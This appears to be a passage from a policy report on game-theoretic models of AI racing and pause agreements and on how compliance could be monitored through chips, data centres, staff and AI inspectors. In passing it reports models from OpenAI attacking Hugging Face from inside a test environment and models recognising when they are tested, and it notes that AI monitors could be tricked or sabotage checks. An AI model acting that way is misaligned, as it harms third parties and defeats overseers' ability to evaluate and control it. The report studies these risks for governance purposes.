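Racing has a payoff of 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The agreement stops being supportable at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement needs a window of only 3.45 months and lasts until month 31.8. By then, the leader would restart on schedule before a new breakout could overtake it, so the agreement in effect lasts for the full 36-month pause. At double the cost, the agreement would need a window of 13.8 months, and it never starts.

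In the field trials, cheaper monitoring raised the chance of noticing a breach. In this example, it also makes countries willing to buy enough monitoring, an effect the trials could not measure. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause from just over half its planned length to nearly all of it. The AI Futures Project's plan would last five years, however, compared with 36 months in this example.

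Slow decisions also shorten the window. If a government needs one month to restart its programme after an alarm, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, or to month 10.9 with a two-month delay. Chips that double every three months instead of six have the same effect as the two-month delay. A fixed inspection standard can also become inadequate without anybody noticing. Monitors who reliably find a secret programme within ten months are good enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower needs only 8.6 months to overtake.

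Under the model, a pause on chips that kept both countries from adding compute would stop the follower's catch-up time from falling, but the countries would be giving up more than model development. Freezing AI at a lower level, as *AI breakout time* proposes, would lengthen the time a cheat needs to reach dangerous capabilities. The proposal includes destroying some existing systems' weights, the files that contain a trained model.

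### Rivals who are nearly level

A lead gives a country time because the other side must close the gap before it can pull ahead. Gan recalculated the dates for rivals that are more evenly matched. In some versions the follower stays six months behind but has more compute of its own, so it depends less on learning from the leader. In others the countries are level in both compute and capability. A breakout then puts the cheating country ahead at once, so Gan assumed it wins only if it builds a lead of a certain length.

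| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Last month the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, 81% of the follower's progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months apart, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months apart, equal compute and no diffusion | 4.4 | never |
| Level, a 12-month lead decides the contest | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Level, a 9-month lead decides it | 9.0 | 5.7 |
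| Level, a 6-month lead decides it | 6.0 | never |

Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the baseline follower. Cheaper monitoring matters most in this case. If monitoring cost half as much, the 4.4-month window would be long enough for an agreement to begin.

Companies that compete head to head, with similar chips and models, would be nearer the lower rows than the top one. This complicates Amodei's plan, which starts with companies in democratic countries. He expected those companies to reach agreement more easily than rival states would, and they may well trust one another more, but Gan's calculations suggest that they would have less time to respond to a breach.

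Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reached a similar result with a different model, in which two states choose between racing and pausing on the way to superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities. Racing is most tempting when the states are about even. They also describe a case in which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Unequal prospects also make an agreement harder to sustain in Gan's model. A follower that expects only 45% of the control in an open race, instead of half, gains less from an agreement and is more tempted to break out, so the last supportable date falls from month 18.9 to 10.8.

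### Safety research as part of the bargain

An agreement could also commit both countries to the same amount of safety research and have the monitors check it. In Gan's baseline simulation, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate, and a 36-month pause carries a 2.3% chance of catastrophe. If the follower matched the leader's rate for as long as both complied, the simulated chance would fall to 1.6%.

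He then applied that cut to the risk in the game, lowering it from 10% to 6.8%. Mutual restraint is now worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. Each country gains less by breaking out, and will pay for more monitoring because it has more to lose. Both effects shorten the window they can tolerate to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts to month 25.5, even though the follower catches up as fast as before.

Checking safety work also costs money, but there is still a gain as long as this raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%. Inspectors already on site to verify a pause might check the safety programme for little extra cost, although judging the quality of research is harder than judging whether a machine is running.

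### Where the model is weakest

The monitoring cost in the model covers resources such as inspectors and equipment. It leaves out the transparency-security trade-off, as Gan acknowledges. Secrets leaked through monitoring would probably make it harder to accept and speed up diffusion, which shortens the window. In his calculations, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads to the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so monitoring that gave away methods would shorten it. Even if AI makes monitoring cheaper, it may not reduce the risk of leaks.

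The model also treats being overtaken as a defeat. In the baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day and goes unanswered for 36 months overtakes the frozen leader. But the leader restarts on schedule, advances much faster, and is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only getting there first mattered, the follower's breakout would achieve nothing and there would be little to deter. The window is the right measure if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

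Even when the agreement can be sustained, racing remains an equilibrium. At the start of the pause, with just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that pauses while its rival advances expects a payoff of about 0.73, compared with 1 if it also races. Monitoring has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which both countries still cheat if each expects the other to.

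The agreement can survive some doubt between the parties if they pay for more than the minimum monitoring. Both countries prefer the cheapest amount that works, 0.0319 findings a month, but at that level a country is exactly indifferent between complying and cheating even if it is certain that its rival complies, so any doubt makes racing the better choice. At 0.05 findings a month, which both would still pay for, a country does better to comply if it thinks its rival is at least 43% likely to do the same. Information matters similarly in Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where endless racing can sustain itself when news about the rival travels slowly but not when it travels fast.

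All the dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and that the dates are conditional on his inputs rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last. The catch-up times are based on a scenario from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Its figures of 18 months for full-speed development and six months for the follower's lag are its forecasters' judgments.

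*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) instead gives each player 2 a round when both develop unsafely and only 1 when both are careful. Over the whole game, careful play earns 59, and unsafe play earns 68 if no disaster happens. Mutual caution is therefore better only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Below that, the players would gain nothing from an agreement to be careful, so no amount of monitoring would make them want one.

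Perceived danger matters just as much in Gan's game, but more of it does not always help. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe when both countries race at 40%. With his other inputs unchanged, the agreement cannot start if the countries think this chance is below about 27%, because the pause is then worth too little to justify the monitoring. If they think it is above about 53%, they would rather let a cheating country win than resume racing against it. Each country then knows that the other will not respond to a breakout, so even perfect monitoring deters nobody.

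Gan found the same pattern when he replaced his chosen risks with those from his own simulation, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader's threat to restart is not believable until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. By month 10.4 the window has shrunk too far for the agreement to hold, so it can last about four months. In a milder version, where the chance of catastrophe is 28%, the threat works from the start, but monitoring is worthwhile only until month 0.1.

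Barrett noticed something similar in environmental treaties, where cooperation is often hardest when countries have the most to gain from it. Large gains from cooperating usually go with large gains from free-riding, so deterring free-riders takes heavy penalties, which countries are reluctant to impose. In an AI pause, the penalty for cheating is a return to racing. The more each side fears a race, the less willing it is to impose that penalty, and the less the other side is deterred by the prospect of being caught.

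## How speed of detection and trust between rivals change a race

Gan's clock gives the time monitors have to find a breakout. His model assumes that each side knows what its rival wants and that every alarm is true. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh use two models to study how fast news travels between rivals and what each believes about the other. Older work on repeated games covers news that may be wrong.

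### When each firm can see the other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, they face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end all profits. This risk depends only on how far the leader has advanced.

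If two firms are racing and each sees at once when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point. That is the point where a little more progress would raise a firm's profit too little to justify the risk, even if its rival stood still. Either firm can stop there, confident that the other will stop too, and will do better than if it had kept racing. The same reasoning extends to more than two firms.

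That point can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, if one unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 30% a year, and pulling ahead of an equal rival wins market share worth another 50%. The rate of disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half each year. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot, both firms stop when the rate reaches 0.8, the sum of the two gains. This takes about three and a half years, and by then the chance that a disaster has happened is 78%.

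Market shares do not change when both firms advance together, so the pair would do best to stop when the rate reaches 0.3. That happens after one year, when the chance of a disaster is 22%. Even if the firms could see each other perfectly, they would not stop then, because a firm that did would lose customers to a rival that carried on. No equilibrium of the example ends the race before about 1.9 years.

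These results depend on the assumption that stopping is permanent. If firms could resume, the threat of resuming might persuade both to stop earlier, but Fudenberg and Koh note that such threats could also prolong the race.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that when a firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped. It is waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, whereas monitors in Gan's model look for a secret programme, so hearing nothing is mildly reassuring.

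When a firm stops first, its technology stands still while its rival's improves, and the danger continues because the rival keeps advancing until it finds out. If the rival takes long enough to find out, stopping first is worse than racing forever, so two firms that both expect a race will both race until disaster strikes.

Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, h the rate of disaster, and r the rate at which firms discount future profits. When these rates are constant and h is larger than a, racing for ever can sustain itself only if the average delay is longer than

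(h − a + b) / (ra).

With the paper's values of a = 0.5, b = 0.25, h = 1 and r = 0.1, the limit is 15 years. It is this long because racing is extremely dangerous, with a 63% chance of disaster each year. The limit is shorter if firms are more impatient, falling to five years at r = 0.3.

When news travels faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, because the second to stop keeps the small lead it gains before the news arrives. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other, as in a war of attrition. The wait is short because the lead is worth little when news is fast, and every extra month of racing endangers both firms.

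With the same values and an average delay of one month, the first firm to stop does so after about two weeks on average, and the second stops about a month later. Those six weeks of extra racing carry a 12% chance of disaster at that rate. The firms could avoid much of this risk by stopping together on an agreed date, which is also an equilibrium if each is sure the other will keep to it.

### Doubt about the rival

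Fudenberg and Koh suppose each firm may be rational or a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever its rival does. They define trust as the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. A developer that thinks the danger is invented, or whose government orders it to continue, would behave like the crazy type without being irrational.

There are now two ways to stop, and each needs a different amount of trust. A firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows when the news arrives. Or both can stop on an agreed date, each trusting the other to do the same. The model has three zones:

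- **Low trust:** rational firms race for ever in every equilibrium.
- **Medium trust:** stopping together on an agreed date is an equilibrium, and so is racing for ever, but neither firm will stop first.
- **High trust:** stopping first pays, and the chance that two rational firms race for ever falls quickly as trust rises.

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival responds sooner. But it also weakens an agreement to stop on the same day. On that day, each firm can keep racing until it has proof that its rival stopped. When detection is slow, waiting for proof means a long period of danger, so a firm may as well keep its word. When detection is faster, waiting adds little danger, so both firms keep racing and neither gets the proof it is waiting for.

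The table applies the paper's formulas to the same values as before. Trust is given as a probability, and the middle column shows the lowest trust at which rational firms can stop.

| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | Least trust for any stopping | Least trust for stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
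| 1 month | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Suppose two firms each think there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. If the average detection delay is more than about 2.3 years, they can agree on a date to stop and keep to it. If it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. Below about seven months, they can stop again because one firm is willing to stop first. Better monitoring therefore makes things worse before it makes them better, and stopping is hardest when the delay is about 13 months.

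The required trust is this low because racing is nearly certain to end in disaster. If the rate of disaster is 0.6 a year rather than 1, a one-year delay in detection requires about 26% trust instead of 11%. Some trust is necessary even with instant detection. The firms in the original example need to think each other about 4.7% likely to be rational, because a firm that stops while a crazy rival keeps racing loses its position and remains in danger.

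High trust protects rational firms from each other, but not from crazy firms. With a one-month delay and trust of 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 0.3%. Yet if each firm really has a 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two is crazy, and one crazy firm is enough to cause the disaster.

### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

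Most of the executives calling for restraint wanted less than a permanent stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed s, slower than the firms can go. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the danger can grow with the distance, and it lasts until the threshold catches up, even if both firms have paused. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed s.

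With a constant rate of disaster h above the threshold, three regions follow:

1. If h is below (1 − s)(a − b), firms that start level on the threshold cannot keep pacing. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster than pacing does, and the extra growth outweighs the risk.
2. If h is between (1 − s)(a − b) and (1 − s)a, pacing and racing are both equilibria.
3. If h is above (1 − s)a, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. A firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

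When the danger depends on distance, the model replaces h with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value. With a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the boundaries are 0.125 and 0.25 a year. They fall to 0.025 and 0.05 if safety advances at nine-tenths of full speed. Faster safety work favours pacing because a firm gives up less by keeping to the threshold. Patient firms are also more likely to pace when the danger grows with distance, because they care more about the risk that builds up later in a race.

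In the middle region the firms are in something like the assurance game, and a leader must decide whether to slow down without knowing how its rival will respond. In one of the paper's examples, the leader starts on the threshold with its rival a little behind. Racing at once gives the leader a payoff of 0.3448. If the leader slows down until the rival draws level and the rival then goes on racing, the leader gets 0.3396. If they both pace from then on, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will pace too.

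A failed attempt lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5%, because the leader can start racing again. A firm whose stop is permanent risks much more. But the leader has to start close to the threshold. If safety is far behind, waiting for it means too much lost growth and continued danger, so the leader races forever.

### What a gap before release hides

The analysis so far assumes each firm can see its rival's capabilities as they grow. AI companies build models some time before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and rivals learn of the capability only at deployment.

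A firm that secretly races during the lag gains on its rival at a rate of full speed minus s. If the lag is one year and s is half of full speed, the firm builds a lead worth six months of full-speed work before the rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it cannot go faster than full speed, so the lead lasts. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which increases the incentive to cheat.

The table shows the longest lag at which pacing remains an equilibrium, calculated from the model with the same a, b and s and a discount rate of 0.3.

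| Rate of disaster above the threshold, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| below 0.125 | none |
| 0.13 | about 3 months |
| 0.15 | about 14 months |
| 0.20 | about 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | any |

Monitoring changes the outcome only in the middle rows, where the danger is moderate. When the danger is slight, pacing isn't worthwhile however open the firms are, and when it is great enough, each firm paces without watching the other. In Gan's model, too much danger makes the agreement fail because nobody would carry out the threat to race. The results differ because a lone racer in Gan's game can still win a large prize, whereas here the danger outweighs anything it would gain.

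Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in a company, such as METR, could shorten or remove the lag by tracking the company's internal research. This is close to the first step of Amodei's plan. Most of the lag would remain if evaluators saw only finished models just before release.

The model probably understates how much the lag matters, because it assumes an AI system is harmless and useless until release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment, and a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. A hidden lead could therefore grow by itself and become dangerous before anyone outside the company knew.

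### Signals that may be wrong

In both models, news may be late but is never false. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies partners who see only noisy signs of each other's conduct. When monitoring is perfect, making the partners more patient, letting them change course more often and giving them reports sooner all have the same effect. When monitoring is noisy, more patience always helps cooperation, but if the partners are already patient, letting them act more often or giving them reports sooner reduces it.

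An invented example shows how slower reports can help. Two developers are both holding back their pace, and an alarm about one of them sends both back to racing for a while. Each month, the alarm has a 10% chance of sounding if the developer complies and a 50% chance if it cheats. Cheating for a month gains the developer 1 unit, so to be deterred it must lose at least 1/(0.5 − 0.1) = 2.5 units from the race. With a loss of 2.5 units, a developer that always complies loses an average of 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 units a month to false alarms.

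Now suppose the monitors report only once a quarter, and a race begins only if all three months look bad. Cheating in one month raises the chance of a race from 0.1% to 0.5%, so the loss from a race must be at least 1/0.004 = 250 to deter cheating. The expected loss from false alarms is again 0.25, but per quarter rather than per month, so the monthly loss is a third of what it was.

The results have to stay secret until the quarter ends. If the monitors published them monthly, the developer would know after a clean first month that it could not be punished for that quarter, and it could cheat for the other two months.

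Slower reports reduce false alarms only by making the penalty a hundred times heavier, which is possible only if the developers care a great deal about the distant future. Such a penalty is also the opposite of a graduated sanction. A developer that cheats has up to three months before anyone responds, which would be acceptable for a rule about safety tests but could be disastrous for a breakout.

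The kind of signal also limits which penalties can work. *The Role of Information in Repeated Games With Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) shows that when two players can change course often, signals that arrive as sudden events can support penalties that hurt both players as well as penalties that transfer value from one to the other, while signals that fluctuate continuously can support only transfers. Going back to racing hurts both developers, so it is a suitable penalty when the evidence is a sudden event, such as the discovery of an undeclared training run. A slow drift in a data centre's power use would be a better basis for a payment to the rival.

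Accuracy matters more generally too. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that what players can gain by deviating from an equilibrium has an upper limit, which depends on how patient they are, how much payoffs vary and how detectable the deviation is. Cooperation becomes impossible when detectability in each period is small compared with the players' impatience. For an alarm that sounds with probability f when a developer complies and q when it cheats, detectability is

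(q − f)² / (f(1 − f)).

The alarm in the example scores about 1.8. Cutting its false alarm rate from 10% to 5% raises the score to about 4.3. Improving the chance of catching a cheat from 50% to 72% instead would raise it by the same amount. Reporting daily instead of monthly doesn't improve the score if each daily report carries only a thirtieth of the information in a monthly one.

### More developers, and more to see

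Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms, but the frontier has five or six. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, found that when the noise in monitoring each player is independent, cooperation is impossible if monitoring yields too little information per player relative to how impatient the players are. Monitoring that is adequate for two developers may therefore be inadequate for six. Having more firms may also make a race more dangerous, apart from its effect on monitoring. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

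Knowing more about a rival can also make cheating easier. Cartels are a useful comparison because their members cannot go to court to enforce a deal. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, showed that a cartel can sometimes sustain higher profits when its members cannot see one another's actions and results, since better information helps a member cheat more profitably. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, describe a real bidding ring that, when it feared defection, hid the winning bid from the designated losers so that they could not be sure of undercutting it.

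A developer that knew exactly how far its rivals had progressed could work out how large a secret effort it would need to overtake them. Monitors who reported only whether each developer had kept the rules would help cheaters less and leak fewer secrets.

### Speed, accuracy and trust

The most direct effect of cheap monitoring is faster detection. Software can check logs and chip records continuously, so delays caused by waiting for inspectors or releases could shrink from months to days. The gain would be limited to activity the monitors can access, and governments would not respond any faster.

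Accuracy improves less reliably. Monitors can repeat cheap checks, which helps if the errors are independent. Suppose they run three separate checks with the same error rates as the alarm above and sound the alarm only if at least two detect cheating. False alarms fall from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance of catching a cheat remains 50%. If all three checks rely on the same AI model and it makes the same mistake each time, the error rates don't change. Repeating checks also can't find a data centre that none of them covers.

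Cheap monitoring improves trust least, because monitors observe what a developer is doing, whereas trust concerns what it would do if its rivals slowed down. A developer that plans to race as soon as the others pause looks like an honest one until they do. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did may make those rivals more willing to go first, but it gives Anthropic no new information about them.

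## What can be observed in AI development and what AI monitors add

In the models of racing and pausing, the modeller chooses a number for the quality of monitoring. In practice, that quality depends on what outsiders can observe of AI development. Chips and buildings are physical and fairly easy to find. It is harder to learn what the chips are computing or what researchers have discovered, and hardest to learn what an AI model can do before its developer releases it.

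Much of the research on this comes from groups that want an international halt to advanced AI, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They have a motive to conclude that governments could verify such a halt, but they acknowledge in their reports that many of the methods do not work yet.

### Chips and data centres

The supply of new AI chips is the easiest thing to monitor because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore follow every new chip to the data centre that installs it. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work now, since governments could halt production at any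 factory the inspectors couldn't track.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a fuller search to still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of compute, they would fill 100 sites of 10,000 chips. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, though it was looking only for large sites.

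*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check that a declared chip stays where its owner says it is. The first is inspection, which could start at once: inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras. The second is to have the chip answer signals from servers around the world and measure the delay, which limits how far away the chip can be. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server, since no signal travels faster than light. This method needs no visits, but today's chips are not secure enough against tampering by a state.

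Satellites can find large data centres without anybody's permission. The main sign is the cooling equipment, because a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns it into heat. Joshua Clymer's image classifier for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but acknowledge that this figure depends on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they thought one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

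Electricity records likewise become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 megawatts, but there are far more above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power.

Better training methods will make small sites matter more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. At the slow rate, 1,000 chips would be enough after about two years, and at the fast rate after about seven months. An agreement that limits the size of training runs would have to keep lowering the limit, and would soon depend on finding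 sites that satellites miss. Restricting research into better methods could slow this, but the restriction would need monitoring too.

### What the chips are doing

A data centre that inspectors have found may be training a new model or running finished ones for customers (inference). Monitors have to tell the two apart because most of the proposed agreements would limit training but allow inference.

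Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the owner logs every job, the verifiers rerun a sample of the jobs, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the agreement bans training runs above 2 million chip-hours. If the verifiers confirm 5.5 million chip-hours of permitted work, the remaining 1.7 million are too few for a breach. If they can confirm only 5 million, the remaining 2.2 million are enough for one, and even an owner that complied cannot show that it did. The accounts also have to total the unexplained hours across months and sites.

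Running jobs again requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order". Measuring power use from outside reveals less, and they doubted it would work against a state that wanted to mislead the monitors. It would work better if the verifiers first had temporary access to the code to learn what ordinary jobs look like. A simpler method would limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside, fast enough to send text to customers but too slow to take part efficiently in a large training run. They thought owners could do this with minor changes to existing technology.

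Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine such methods into six layers. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer should work largely independently of the others. If three independent layers each had a 40% chance of finding a breach, at least one would find it 78% of the time. Governments could use the human layers with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until engineers had made substantial progress on them.

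Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules about data-centre computing if they adopted them immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. That effort means designing and installing special hardware in data centres, and building one data centre that every party has verified. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for instance that verification has to cover small data centres and computers doing secret military work. Even so, Amodei's warning about a botnet concerned the next 6 to 12 months, so restraint in the near term would have to rely mostly on people.

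### Research, staff and unreleased models

A developer that accepts a limit on computing power can still improve its models by finding better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms for checking limits on research. Eight are for detecting covert projects, 12 apply to declared organisations such as OpenAI, five check how declared chips are used, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Scher notes that five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the ordinary sense, though they might still make rivals more confident.

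Research is hard to monitor because much of it needs few chips. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. That is about 1/1,250 the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. Scher knows of no method that could find all such clusters.

Inspectors may still be able to detect forbidden research at hidden sites. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger clusters to find out which ones are useful. Anyone who wants to train a powerful model with a new method will also probably want the largest data centres, which inspectors already know about. By reviewing the training code there, inspectors could discover forbidden research done elsewhere, even if nobody finds the site.

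Scher guesses that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Whistleblowing, like interviews, needs no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy this. Scher also estimates, informally, that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, leaving much less for monitors to find. But that reduction would come from criminal law, so it wouldn't help developers trying to cooperate without an outside enforcer.

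Staff become a weaker source of evidence as AI takes over their work. A secret project that needs 50 researchers has 50 people who might reveal it, while one that uses mostly AI agents might have three. However, Scher notes that rules for AI agents have an advantage, because intensive surveillance of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of employees.

Unreleased models are the hardest to monitor. Outside evaluators have usually tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst accidents could happen while a company is using a model internally, before release. The danger also depends on the company's controls, which a test of the model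 does not examine. Some models also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders also inspect the later stages of training, including intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and the developer's response to warning signs.

After training, a model becomes much harder to control. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it. The weights of the leading openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If two rivals agreed to delete a dangerous model, neither could prove that it had deleted every copy. Monitoring is therefore most likely to work before and during training.

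### What AI adds

AI monitors help mainly by reading records, because developers produce far more of them than people can check. Suppose staff and AI agents at one company run 10,000 computing jobs a day, and an inspector needs ten minutes to review each. Reviewing them all would take about 1,667 hours a day, or about 208 inspectors working eight-hour shifts.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that international inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The 208 people would cost $17 million to $27 million a year at inspectors' pay and more than $100 million at engineers' pay. If AI did the first reading, the inspectors could have a few hundred jobs to check instead of 10,000.

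The four main uses of AI in monitoring are at different stages:

| Use | What exists | What is only proposed | What is known about cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code, logs and messages | AI tools that review code for bugs and security flaws | Screening all research at rival developers for breaches | Developers already keep many of the logs |
| Flagging unusual workloads | Tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, and filters on what users ask AI models | Recognising forbidden AI research, even when a state tries to mislead the monitor | Stronger versions need new sensors, network devices and trusted computers |
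| A jointly built evaluation program | Chips with protected areas that can run approved code | A program that rivals trust to test one another's models | Needs a data centre that both sides have verified |
| An inspector that reports only a verdict | Tests on six narrow verification tasks | Use across a whole developer or between states | No firm figure |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that inspectors could direct a company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search its records for possible violations. Scher similarly proposes that an AI screen all the code, experiment logs and research documents at high-risk organisations. He raises two difficulties. Outsiders have to know that the screening happens every time, and that the AI does it well, meaning that it can't be tricked, isn't trying to sabotage the check, and understands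 the research.

Flagging workloads is closest to the dust sensors on Gujarat's chimneys, because the monitor looks at measurements and does not read the work itself. It could compare a job's power draw, memory use and user with those of earlier jobs. This works best for rules that match a physical pattern, such as a ban on all training. A rule against research that makes AI generally more capable is much harder to check this way. Developers could also detect forbidden research by extending the filters they already run on their models' conversations. Scher expects this to take little effort, but thinks it would be much harder to prove to outsiders that the filters cover every conversation.

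A jointly built evaluation program would let a developer show that its model lacks a banned ability without handing the model over. Both sides would approve the test code, run it on protected hardware, and see the result. The idea depends on what Scher and Thiergart call "favorable developments in AI technology", and they warn that existing chips might not be secure enough against a state. Even a program that everyone trusts may be a poor test, because AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, according to MIRI's *Summary* (updated in 2026) of their report.

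The most distinctive possibility is an AI inspector that sees a developer's secrets but reports only a verdict. In Scher's version, an AI reads the code and might report, for example, that it contains a new training algorithm without revealing the algorithm. A human inspector would remember the code and may later work for a competitor. Software can start each job with no memory of the last one, which protects the secrets as long as the developer can check that no information other than the verdict got out.

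### When most alarms are false

Suppose an AI monitor checks every developer once a day and raises one false alarm per 1,000 checks. Each developer breaks the rules on one day in 10,000, and the monitor catches 90% of breaches. Over a million checks, it catches 90 of 100 breaches and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

Six developers add up to 2,190 developer-days a year, so they would get about two false alarms a year and a real one about every five years. This monitor catches far more than the 32% of breakouts that was enough in Li Gan's model of a pause, but rivals who treated each alarm as proof of a breakout would be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

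| Monitor | Real alarms per million developer-days | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Catches every breach | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One false alarm per 10,000 developer-days | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| As above, but breaches are ten times rarer | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| A second, independent check confirms each alarm | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| The second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 500 | 14% |

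Reducing false alarms gives rivals much more reason to trust an alarm, while catching more breaches adds little. If monitoring deters cheating, breaches become rarer and a larger share of alarms is false, so rivals may stop taking alarms seriously.

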